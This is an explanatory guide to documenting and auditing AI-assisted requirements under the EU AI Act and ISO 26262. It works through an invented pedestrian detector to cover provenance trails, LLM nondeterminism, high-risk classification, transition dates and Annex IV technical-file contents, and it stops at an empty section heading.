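# Auditing and tracing AI-assisted requirements and technical documentation under the EU AI Act and ISO 26262

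## What is being documented, and where AI enters the paperwork

Technical documentation is the written account of what an engineered product must do, how its makers designed it and how they tested it. Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires this documentation for every high-risk AI system. A system is high-risk if it falls under Article 6 because of its use, or because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. The provider, meaning the person or company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, is responsible for the documentation. Article 12 also requires the system to record events automatically while it runs. In the car industry, engineers working under ISO 26262, an older international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, link each safety requirement to the hazard behind it and to the test that checks it.

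Large language models, programs that generate text from a written instruction, now draft many of these documents. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) identifies possible uses for them at nearly every stage of the engineering cycle, including deriving requirements from system descriptions or legal texts, checking a set of requirements for contradictions, linking requirements to test cases, updating manuals, and gathering evidence before release. The survey covers engineered products with or without AI. When a company uses a language model to draft the paperwork for an AI system, both the product and its paperwork involve AI.

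### The pedestrian detector

The running example is an invented company that makes a camera-based pedestrian detector, software that takes in video frames and reports the people in view and their distance. The company sells the same detector for two uses. In a traffic-signal controller, the detector's reports hold cars at red while someone is still crossing. In a car, they trigger emergency braking. The intended use matters legally as well as technically, because under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.

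One of the detector's requirements has the number R-17:

> The detector shall report a pedestrian at 5 to 40 m within 300 ms in at least 99% of cases, by day and night.

An engineer wrote R-17 with a drafting tool, which is a language model and surrounding software that help write or link requirements and documents. The tool's first draft left out "and night", which the engineer added. Without those words, a detector that failed after dusk could pass every test written against R-17, and the documents would still look complete.

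### Requirements, trace links, provenance trails, technical files and safety cases

A requirement is a checkable statement of what a system must do or a property it must have. *System Requirements Definition*, by Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan, starts with a need in the user's terms (the coffee maker should stop heating at the temperature the user chose) and turns it into a requirement on the machine. It treats every requirement as an engineering decision and recommends storing a rationale beside it, including the source of any number. For R-17, the rationale would explain the 40 m, the 300 ms and the 99%.

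Published requirements look much the same. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) released the full documents for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. One requirement sets an accuracy of 93% for pedestrians within 80 m. According to the recorded rationale, the team took the 93% from an example in AMLAS, a University of York guide to arguing the safety of machine learning.

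A trace link is a recorded connection between two items, such as a hazard and a requirement. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Kelly, Zafar and colleagues, 2024) defines traceability partly as the ability to link the products of different stages of development. In SMIRK, the hazard of a missed pedestrian is linked to a requirement to recognise pedestrians whenever a collision is less than four seconds away, and that requirement is linked to percentages like the 93%. R-17 would link back to a similar hazard and forward to its tests. But each link is somebody's assertion. If the only linked test used daytime video, the night half of R-17 would remain unchecked despite the link.

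A provenance trail is the dated record of who or what produced each version of an item, from which inputs, and who accepted it and why. *PROV-DM*, the data model from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the things, activities and people involved in producing something, which can be used to judge whether to trust the result. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) gives the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart and uses the record to trace the chart back to the government dataset, the step that grouped the figures by region, and the man who compiled it. In this model, software can share responsibility for an activity with a person, and every revision is a new item. R-17 therefore has at least two versions in its trail, one from the drafting tool and one from the engineer.

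The trail also needs to record approvals. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that technical histories often omit who approved a change and why, and it puts approvals and waivers in the same dated record as the technical events. R-17 becomes an accepted decision once a named person with the authority to do so approves it for use.

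The technical file is the documentation that Article 11 and Annex IV of the AI Act require. Under the consolidated text of July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 11*, the provider must draw up the file before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date and write it to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which include the intended purpose, the key design choices with their rationale, and test reports that the responsible persons have dated and signed. If the detector counts as high-risk, a signed report of its night tests belongs in the file.

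A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case for SMIRK's machine-learning component draws on 34 separate items and is deliberately limited to one driver-assistance function on simulated rural roads. Borg and colleagues say nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Readers can check a technical file for gaps against the list in the law it follows, whereas a safety case has to persuade them, and they can challenge any step of its argument.

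### The system under documentation and the tool that writes

"AI documentation" can mean documentation of an AI system or documentation that an AI helped to write. AI is used to write some, but not all, of the documentation for both AI systems and other systems.

| | People write the documents unaided | A drafting tool helps to write them |
|---|---|---|
| **The product contains AI** | SMIRK, whose requirements Borg and colleagues wrote and inspected themselves | The pedestrian detector and R-17 |
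| **The product contains no AI** | A conventional brake controller with a hand-written specification | The same brake controller with requirements from a language model |

The legal duty depends on the product, not on how its documentation was written. A brake controller that runs on fixed rules does not become an AI system because a language model wrote its specification, and the detector's provider must comply with Article 11 even if people write every page. The drafting tool can still appear in the detector's technical file, because the European Commission's text of Annex IV calls for a description of how the provider developed the system, including, where relevant, any third-party tools and how the provider used them.

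Evidence about the drafting tool does not apply to the detector either, or vice versa. If the company shows that its drafting tool produces well-worded requirements 98 times in 100, it has not shown how often the detector misses a pedestrian. Likewise, an excellent detection record at night would not be evidence that the drafting tool's next sentence will be well worded. The two are easy to confuse because the same terms are used for both. A "log" may hold the detector's reports at a crossing or the prompts an engineer typed, and "human oversight" may refer to a driver or to a reviewer of text.

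A language model can be the system documented in one company's file and the tool used to draft another company's file. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that drafts notes of medical visits, which clinicians then accept, edit or overwrite. Clinicians use the assistant as a writing aid, but when a hospital looks into delayed follow-up care, it is the system under investigation, and the investigators need its version history and settings.

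### How a drafting tool produces a requirement

The engineer begins with a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language such as "write a detection requirement for the pedestrian detector". A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so many tools first search the project's documents and supply the most relevant passages along with the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. For R-17, the search might return part of the hazard analysis and a summary of earlier camera trials. The model generates a draft from the prompt and these passages, and the engineer accepts, changes or discards it. If the search returned only passages from daytime trials, that would be enough to explain why "and night" is missing.

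Otten and colleagues describe four levels of AI autonomy. At the first, a model only improves text a person has written. At the second, it proposes drafts for a person to explicitly approve, as happened with R-17. At the third, it produces whole sets of requirements while people monitor it, and at the fourth, its output goes into use unsupervised. Otten and colleagues place automated requirement generation in their medium risk class, where people have to confirm that the output is correct and traceable.

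The same prompt can produce a different draft on the next attempt. A language model generates text in tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes how the model computes a probability for every possible next token at each step, and the software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely token.

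Suppose that after "by day" the model gives "and" a probability of 0.6 and a full stop 0.4. At temperature 1, four drafts in ten end there and leave out night. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so the full stop's probability falls to 0.16 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 31%. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so in principle every draft continues with "and".

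Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) describes a test that gave a large open model the same short request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

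The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. An engineer's draft can therefore depend on how busy the server was. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered and got 1,000 identical answers, but the new calculations were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that the standard software finished in 26.

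These disturbances have the most effect when two continuations are both plausible. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities over repeated runs of four small models on chips from NVIDIA and Huawei. The shifts were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. A model may therefore switch between "by day" and "by day and night" from one run to the next, though it will probably repeat a stock phrase exactly.

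The output can also change for more ordinary reasons. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change the output a great deal, which Otten and colleagues list among the main technical obstacles to repeatable engineering work. When the project's documents change, the search returns different passages. The company that hosts the model may also replace it with a new version under the same name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, so the output changes even when everything else stays the same.

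An auditor who reruns the prompt for R-17 next year may well get a different sentence, and the difference would prove nothing about how the original was produced. So the company has to save the original draft when it is generated. Repeatability also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a perfectly repeatable tool could leave out "and night" on every run.

### If everything is in order

Suppose the company has done all of this well and its technical file has no gaps. R-17 has its rationale and its link to a hazard, its trail contains the defective first draft and the correction, a named engineer approved it, and signed reports for day and night show that the detector met the requirement.

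R-17 sets no limit on false alarms, so a detector that reported a pedestrian at every distance in every frame would satisfy it. At the crossing, cars would wait at red lights when nobody was crossing. In the car, the result would be what Borg and colleagues call ghost braking, a hazard they rate as potentially fatal and almost impossible for the driver to counteract. SMIRK has a separate requirement that caps false detections. The company may have one too, but a reader has to know to look for it. The word "cases" is also ambiguous. It could mean single frames or whole crossings, and 99% of frames is a very different achievement from 99% of crossings.

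Distance is a harder problem. At 90 km/h, a car travels 7.5 m in the 300 ms that R-17 allows, and hard braking on a dry road, at about 8 m/s², takes another 39 m. The car therefore needs more than 46 m to stop, but R-17 only covers distances up to 40 m. A detector that only just met R-17 would trigger the brakes too late, even if all the documentation were complete. The same 40 m might be enough for the traffic signal.

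Katz and colleagues distinguish whether a requirement is well formed from whether it is the right one. Borg and colleagues point out that a whole system can meet ISO 26262 and still be hazardous, because the standard deals with malfunctions, and a detector can work exactly as designed and still not detect well enough. Someone who has read complete and orderly records may therefore still not know whether the detector is good enough.

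## Working out which rules apply and from when

The AI Act will require a technical file and an operating log for the pedestrian detector when it controls traffic signals for certain road operators, but does not directly require either when the same detector brakes a car. A provider therefore has to classify each use separately, under articles that changed in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows what lawmakers added and deleted.

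For the detector, the classification comes down to three questions:

1. Is it a safety component, meaning a part that protects people or property, or endangers them if it fails?
2. Does Annex III list the intended use? If so, the detector is high-risk under Article 6(2), and Articles 11 and 12 apply.
3. Does a law in Annex I cover the product that contains it, and must an outside body assess that product before sale? If so, the detector is high-risk under Article 6(1). Articles 11 and 12 apply if that law is in Section A of the annex, but not if it is in Section B.

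Which rules apply, and from when, depends on the detector's intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A sentence that a drafting tool adds to a brochure can therefore change the detector's classification.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, offer worked examples. They are not binding and predate the July amendments. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

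### Is the detector a safety component?

Under the amended definition in Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if the provider intends it to serve a protective purpose (a safety function) or if its malfunction would endanger people or property. The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of matters such as user assistance, efficiency or convenience, but under Article 6(1b) the exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

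Borderline cases depend on Article 6(1b). The European Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. This software is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is to save energy. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because a fault would cause only a cold room or a higher bill. Lane assistance is one even if the car maker sells it as a comfort feature, because a sudden steering error could cause a collision. These examples come from the May draft, but they should still apply because lawmakers kept the part of the definition that covers failure.

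The detector's purpose alone is enough to meet the test, since both uses are meant to keep cars from hitting people. Relabelling the crossing version as a tool for smoother traffic would not help the company much, because if the detector missed a pedestrian, cars could still get a green light while someone is in the road.

### The crossing: Annex III

Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give as one high-risk example a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly. A platform that only analyses traffic flow, without triggering changes, falls outside point 2. The detector belongs with the first example because its reports change what the signal does.

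Whether the system is high-risk also depends on the buyer. On the Commission's reading, it is high-risk only if the provider intends it for a road authority or intelligent transport system operator that a member state has identified as critical under Directive (EU) 2022/2557, a law on the resilience of essential services. The same detector would need no technical file if the company sold it only to operators without that status.

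The company may be unable to find out which operators have critical status, because the Commission does not expect them to disclose it. The Commission suggests that a provider can comply whether or not the operator is critical, or that a critical operator can require compliance in its contract without explaining why. A company that wants to sell to any road authority will probably have to prepare the file for all of them.

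The European Commission also wants the assessment to consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. Suppose the signal always allows enough time for the slowest walker, and the detector can only extend that time. The company could then argue that the fixed timing protects pedestrians and the detector is an extra. That argument fails if the detector can also shorten the crossing time.

Article 6(3) further exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or improve the result of finished human work. The Commission rejects all of these exceptions for an AI fire-alarm controller in a data centre because the controller directly prevents harm, and the same reasoning applies to the detector. A provider that does rely on an exception must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system, and give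 the assessment to the authorities on request, so there is a document to audit even if the provider decides that the detector is not high-risk.

The draft is somewhat inconsistent, since it classes a translation tool for traffic control staff as high-risk although the same chapter excludes systems that are "merely supportive" or informational. The detector is a much clearer case, but a company with a borderline product shouldn't rely too heavily on a single example.

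### The car: Annex I, Section B

Section A of Annex I contains product laws built on a common EU framework, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. Section B contains laws for sectors with their own approval systems, such as vehicles and civil aviation. A new type of car needs official approval before sale, and the detector is a safety component of that car. The detector therefore meets both conditions of Article 6(1) and is a high-risk AI system.

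The detector in the car is classified as high-risk, but the Act does not require a technical file or an operating log for it. Under Article 2(2), as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, only a few provisions apply to high-risk systems in Section B products: the classification rule itself, a provision on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws or deal with transition and review. Articles 11 and 12, which cover the technical file and the log, do not apply. Provisions on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, can also apply later.

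The Act affects cars indirectly. Article 107 amends Regulation (EU) 2018/858, on vehicle approval, and Article 109 amends Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, on vehicle safety. When the Commission adopts certain further rules under those laws for AI safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which include Articles 11 and 12. Neither amending article sets a deadline. Because "take into account" is weaker than "apply", the Commission could copy the requirements, adapt them to existing vehicle approval procedures, or perhaps explain why an existing rule is already sufficient.

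Articles 107 and 109 have applied since 27 July 2026, so they bind the Commission whenever it next uses those powers. In the recitals to the July regulation, lawmakers still expected sectoral laws to incorporate matching requirements "in due course". A car maker should check the Official Journal for any act adopted since then under either power. Other new vehicle rules, such as the 2026 UN regulation on automated driving, are not acts of this kind.

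One signed report on R-17's night tests can therefore have two legal roles for the company. Once the duties apply, the AI Act will require the report in the file for a crossing run by a critical operator, but not for the car, where vehicle approval rules, ISO 26262 or the car maker's contract may well require the same evidence.

### Machinery after the July amendment

Suppose the company also sells the detector to a forklift maker. Machinery used to be in Section A, so Articles 11 and 12 would have applied directly. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery to Section B because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, might overlap.

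Lawmakers gave machinery a firmer replacement than they gave cars. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation (not the AI Act's Annex III). These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must give a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

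Trade unions objected to the move. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the fault lay in the sensors, the training data or the AI system. Ståhl and Romani argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work, and that standards cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

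Their description of machinery as in limbo needs some qualification. The direct duties for Annex I products had not started, and under the new timetable they would not have applied to forklifts before August 2028 anyway. If the Commission delivers on time, there is no gap between the old plan and the new one. The stronger part of the objection is that nobody yet knows what the new requirements will contain or whether they will be on time. Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, but even the draft did not appear until May.

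### The dates, and why they moved

The EU's lawmakers signed the amending regulation on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July. It came into force on 27 July, and it postpones the deadline for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) puts these delays at sixteen and twelve months.

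| System | Place in the Act | Do Articles 11 and 12 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector at a crossing run by a critical operator | Annex III, point 2 | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety component in a lift that needs outside assessment | Annex I, Section A | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Detector in a car | Annex I, Section B | No; later vehicle legislation must take them into account | None set |
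| Detector in a forklift | Annex I, Section B | No; the Machinery Regulation must reflect them | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers attributed the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. They believed that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without justification. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) confirms that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

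Those are good reasons to delay enforcement, but weaker reasons for a provider to delay its records. Annex IV has listed the contents of the technical file since 2024, and the company needs no European standard to write down why R-17 stops at 40 m. One drawback of the delay is that a company has sixteen extra months in which it can put a new crossing detector on the market without a technical file, and Article 111(2) may let it keep selling that detector afterwards.

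### Detectors already on the market

Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the duties apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. If the company lawfully sells one crossing detector in November 2027, it can keep selling identical units in 2029 without a technical file.

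The postponement made this exemption larger. The original text set the cut-off at 2 August 2026 for every system it covered, but the cut-off now moves with the new dates. Under the original dates, the rules would have applied to a crossing detector first sold in March 2027 as soon as it went on sale, but now it is exempt. For lift components and other Section A systems, the cut-off is two years later than before. Companies also have an incentive to sell a first unit just before the cut-off.

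Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The exemption therefore lasts at most 32 months if the company sells its crossing detector to public road authorities, but has no fixed end if it sells only to private operators of transport systems.

The Act does not define a "significant" design change. It does define a "substantial modification", but partly by comparison with the provider's initial conformity assessment, which an exempt detector may never have had. Retraining the detector's model to work at night would probably count as significant, while a new mounting bracket would not. A small software patch is harder to classify. Lawmakers wrote in the recitals that identical units remain exempt "as long as the design" stays unchanged, which sounds stricter than the article, but the article is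 binding.

A company that relies on the exemption will need dated proof of its first sale and a version history showing what has changed since. An auditor should ask for both, because without them the company cannot show that the detector it sells today is the one it sold before the deadline.

### The drafting tool and its supplier

A drafting tool is not normally a safety component under the Act, even though it can contribute to an accident, for instance by leaving "and night" out of R-17. The term covers only components of a product or an AI system, and the tool never becomes part of the detector. Drafting requirements is also not a use listed in Annex III.

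The tool can still be high-risk for other reasons. The European Commission considers a general-purpose system high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses. The customer could also become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1) if it connected the language model behind its drafting tool to the signal controller and let the model decide when to hold the cars.

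Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies AI systems, models, tools, services, components or processes "used or integrated" in that system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

Article 25 clearly covers the supplier of a vision model inside the detector. It is less certain whether it covers the supplier of a drafting tool, because the company used the tool to write the detector's documents, not as part of the detector. A broad reading would include tools used in development, while a narrow one would cover only what runs in the finished system. In May 2026 the European Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

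The company would be wise to get the agreement anyway, because it may have to describe the tool in the technical file. A useful agreement would state the model version, list known weaknesses, require notice before the supplier replaces the model, and let the company export its prompts and drafts.

Free and open-source tools are exempt from Article 25(4), but general-purpose AI models are not, even under an open licence. If the article covers drafting, a company that downloads an open model would need a written agreement with the model's developer, which may be hard to get. The July amendments also allow fines for breaches of Article 25(4). The article applies to the crossing detector from 2 December 2027. Article 2(2) exempts the detector in the car from this article, as well as from Articles 11 and 12.

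## Writing the technical file under Article 11 and Annex IV

Once the duties apply on 2 December 2027, the company will need a technical file for every new crossing detector it offers to critical road operators. Under Article 11(1), the company must have the file ready before sale and keep it up to date. The file must demonstrate that the system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, and give the authorities the information they need to check this.

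A file can contain everything on Annex IV's list and still fail to demonstrate compliance. For example, a complete file might include a signed report showing that the detector found 91% of pedestrians at night, which falls short of R-17. Conversely, a company whose detector never misses anyone has still not complied with Article 11 if the file merely asserts that the detector is accurate.

The requirements in Section 2 cover risk management, data, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and they contain hardly any numbers. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The company therefore has to argue in the technical file why a given level, such as 99% at a crossing, is appropriate.

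Under the timing rule, a test from January 2028 cannot support a detector that went on sale in December 2027. Updates to the file should also leave earlier versions intact, because if a unit running 2027 software is involved in an accident in 2029, investigators need the file that described that software.

### The nine points of Annex IV

A drafting tool can write much of the file from a requirements database, where a company keeps its requirements, their rationales and their trace links. Other parts have to come from running the detector.

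| Point of Annex IV | Who usually has the information | Can a requirements database supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Product managers, the maker of the signal controller | Mostly |
| 2. Design and development | Engineers, data staff, suppliers | Design choices, if someone recorded them; test results, no |
| 3. Performance, limits and oversight | Testers, road operators | Intended limits; measured accuracy, no |
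| 4. Why the metrics suit the system | Safety engineers and testers | It can store the argument, but someone has to make it |
| 5. Risk management | Safety engineers | Mostly, but only a test shows that a safeguard works |
| 6. Changes over the system's life | Whoever manages versions | Yes, with the software's version history |
| 7. Standards applied | Compliance staff | Yes |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | The person who signs for the company | No |
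| 9. Monitoring after sale | Support staff, road operators | The plan; the findings come from detectors in use |

Point 1 covers the intended purpose, the version and how it relates to earlier versions, the hardware, the equipment the system works with, and the instructions for use. The company would name the camera and the compatible signal controllers, and may need the controller's maker to confirm how it exchanges data with the detector. If the database still lists last year's firmware, a drafting tool will write a fluent description of a product the company no longer sells.

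Point 2 is the longest, with eight parts. Besides design choices and tests, which need more space, it covers:

- the development steps, including any ready-made models or outside tools and how the provider used them (a);
- the software's structure and the computing power used to train and test it (c);
- the training data, including where it came from and how people labelled it (d);
- the human oversight that the system needs (e);
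- any changes planned in advance, such as a yearly retraining (f);
- cybersecurity (h).

Several of these require information from people outside the engineering team. A labelling contractor may be the only one who knows how its staff marked a pedestrian half hidden behind a bus. The data description also matters for R-17, because a reader who learns that 3% of the training video was shot at night will examine the night tests much more closely.

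### Point 2(b): design choices and their reasons

Point 2(b) requires the file to describe the key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made", and this includes assumptions about the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The file must also describe what the system is designed to optimise, the expected quality of its output, and any trade-offs the provider made to meet the Act's requirements. Point 2(b) is therefore the legal basis for asking for the reasons behind the numbers in R-17.

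The rationale has to fit the use the file describes. In the car, 300 ms matters because it adds to the stopping distance. At the crossing, a pedestrian walking at 1.2 m/s moves 36 cm in that time. If both products share one database entry that justifies 300 ms by stopping distance, a drafting tool may copy it into the crossing's file, where that reason doesn't apply. The 40 m figure also needs a separate rationale for the crossing, where it should depend on the width of the road and the position of the camera.

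Assumptions are easier to leave out because engineers often don't notice they are making them, and a reader can't challenge an assumption that isn't written down. R-17 might depend on a clean lens, working street lights and pedestrians who are standing up. A detector trained mostly on standing adults may miss a wheelchair user or a small child, who appears lower in the picture.

The main trade-off is probably in setting the detector's threshold, the level of confidence at which it reports a pedestrian. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more pedestrians but also makes cars stop for shadows and bins. Point 2(b) requires the file to explain why the threshold was chosen.

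Annex IV does not require the company to date or sign these explanations, or to say who made each choice. A drafting tool can supply a plausible reason for almost any number, so an engineer who has forgotten why R-17 stops at 40 m can get a convincing explanation in seconds. That explanation may justify the number but have little to do with why the company chose it. The SMIRK team recorded that its 93% came from an example in a guide, which is a rather weak reason, but readers can judge it because it is the real one.

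A record of accepted decisions, with names and dates entered at the time, is the best protection against reasons invented later. The company needs this record to make its documentation under point 2(b) credible, even though Annex IV doesn't explicitly require it.

### Point 2(g): signed test reports

The law is much stricter about the form of testing records. Point 2(g) of Annex IV covers the testing procedures, the test data and its main characteristics, the measures of accuracy and robustness, and possible discriminatory effects. It also requires test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

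Suppose the detector found 96% of pedestrians in its first night test, the company retrained it, and it found 99.3% in the second. A file with only the second report would look better, but the plain meaning of "all" covers both. The failed test is also useful to a reader, because if the company used the same night video both times, the retraining may have fitted the detector to that video. The improvement might then not carry over to other streets.

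The requirements database can hold the test plan, the link from R-17 to the test, and a field marked "passed", but none of these is behavioural evidence. The field records only what a person or script entered, and the annex requires the underlying report and logs. A language model can summarise a report, but it cannot find out how the detector performs at night unless someone tests it then.

A dated signature shows who takes responsibility for a report and when, but it doesn't make a poor test better. If the testers filmed only on dry evenings under bright lamps, their signed report is an accurate record of the detector's performance in those conditions only.

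### Points 3 to 9

Point 3 covers what the system can and cannot do, how accurate it is overall and for particular groups of people, what could go wrong, and how people can oversee it. Overall accuracy can hide failures for a particular group. If one pedestrian in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a detector could miss every wheelchair user, find everyone else, and still reach the 99% in R-17. Only a test with enough wheelchair users would reveal this, and nobody will run one unless a requirement or a reviewer calls for it.

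Under point 4, the company explains why its performance measures suit the system. If 1,000 people are each in view for 100 video frames, a detector that finds pedestrians in 99% of frames misses 1,000 of the 100,000 frames. It could miss one frame per person, which would hardly matter, or every frame of ten people, whom the signal would never detect. Because the percentage is the same in both cases, the company should probably count whole crossings rather than frames, or measure the longest gap in detection during each crossing.

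Point 5 describes the risk management system that Article 9 requires. A hazard list and its trace links supply most of the text. For example, the hazard that the system misses a pedestrian after dark might link to a safeguard that returns the signal to a fixed, longer crossing time when the image is too dark. The database shows that the company thought of the safeguard, but a test is needed to show whether it works.

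Point 6 lists relevant changes over the system's life. The software's version history is a better source for this list than the requirements database, because retraining can change a model's behavior even when the wording of the requirements stays the same.

Points 7 and 8 are mostly clerical. Point 7 is a list of the harmonised standards the provider applied, or a detailed description of its own solutions if it applied none. Point 8 is a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider states that the system complies and takes responsibility for its compliance. The declaration relies on the rest of the file, so it should be added last.

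Point 9 describes how the provider will check performance after sale, including its monitoring plan. The company can write the plan, but the road operators will have much of the information it needs, such as complaints, near misses and the system's operating logs. If the plan relies on an operator's video and no contract requires the operator to provide it, the plan is unlikely to produce much information.

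### Test results that lose their tests

The French bank BNP Paribas has had trouble keeping test results connected to the documents that cite them. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery et al., 2026) describes a year of preparing decisions there on whether to release language models. Engineers ran the tests from a command line and brought a summary slide to the meeting, so reviewers could not examine the numbers. In one review, someone asked which tests produced a score of 0.50 for disclosing that the model is an AI. The answer was in the files, but finding it meant searching a 209-line log for ten responses.

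Staff also wrote the release documents after the tests. When someone repeated or updated a run, the document could lose its connection to the evaluation it described. The detector's file could have the same problem. If the night report dates from March and the company retrained the detector in May, the report's signature is still genuine, but the report describes the detector as it was before retraining.

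The bank's response was VERA, a dashboard that runs public tests on a language model and lets a reviewer open any score to see the tests and answers behind it. Each document it exports identifies the run that produced it. The Act doesn't require this. Quériaux and colleagues present it as their own rule, and it is easy to copy. In the detector's file, every figure would include the identifier of a test run, and every run would identify the exact software version.

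A traceable number can still be misleading. VERA combines four scores into a "Trust Factor" out of 100, and the four models in the published trial got between 58.9 and 67.0. Every model scored 1.000 for robustness, because the setup could not run the full test and substituted a simpler check. Every model also scored 0.728 for privacy, because that test scanned a set of invented bank documents and did not involve the model. These two scores, each weighted at one fifth, together add 34.6 points to every model's total, more than half of it in each case. The paper discloses this, and the dashboard marks the substitute check, but a reader who found only the total in a technical file would not know how much of it came from these two scores.

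Ten staff members then answered questions about an evaluation, first from the raw files and afterwards from the dashboard. Correct answers rose from 27 out of 60 to 42. The typical time per question fell from 56 seconds to 30, although with so few people that difference could be chance (p = 0.064). Everyone used the dashboard second, so practice may account for some of the gain. Only three people correctly counted the tests in the evaluation using the dashboard, compared with seven using the raw files, because the dashboard groups tests by requirement. This is worrying because the number of tests is one of the first things an auditor should want to know. Nine of the ten participants were AI researchers, so the results may not hold for the compliance and risk staff who are supposed to use the dashboard.

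### The quality management system behind the file

The technical file describes one product. Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system, the written policies and procedures it uses to design, test, document and monitor all its high-risk systems. These include procedures for keeping records, managing suppliers and assigning responsibilities. If the file contains a night test report, the quality management system should specify who plans such tests, who may sign the report and what happens when the detector fails.

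CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (October 2025), the draft European standard on quality management systems for AI, requires a provider to review and approve its requirements before the product goes on the market, and to document the outcome. The requirements must be complete, unambiguous, checkable and consistent with one another. R-17 would fail such a review because of the word "cases". Anyone who approves a later change to a document must have access to the background behind it, which is hard to arrange if the only record of the rationale is in a former employee's chat history.

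The draft standard also covers outside suppliers, including those that provide services for "design and development". A hosted drafting tool arguably fits that description. The company would then need criteria for choosing the supplier, regular checks on its performance, and a record of both. So even if Article 25(4) does not cover drafting tools, a company that follows the standard may have to manage the supplier in much the same way.

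Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical file, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. For a detector sold in December 2027, the period runs until December 2037, though a cautious company would count from the last unit it sells. The draft standard suggests keeping documents for at least the lifetime of the system, which for traffic signals can easily be longer than ten years, but it also lets providers follow the legal period.

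Article 18 does not list prompts or rejected drafts, so the first version of R-17, without "and night", has no retention period of its own unless the company makes it part of the file or of its quality records. The draft standard lets a file refer to evidence stored elsewhere, which is practical for thousands of hours of test video but risky for a link to an online drafting tool. If the supplier deletes old conversations after a year, the link will not work for the other nine years of the retention period.

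### The simplified form for smaller companies

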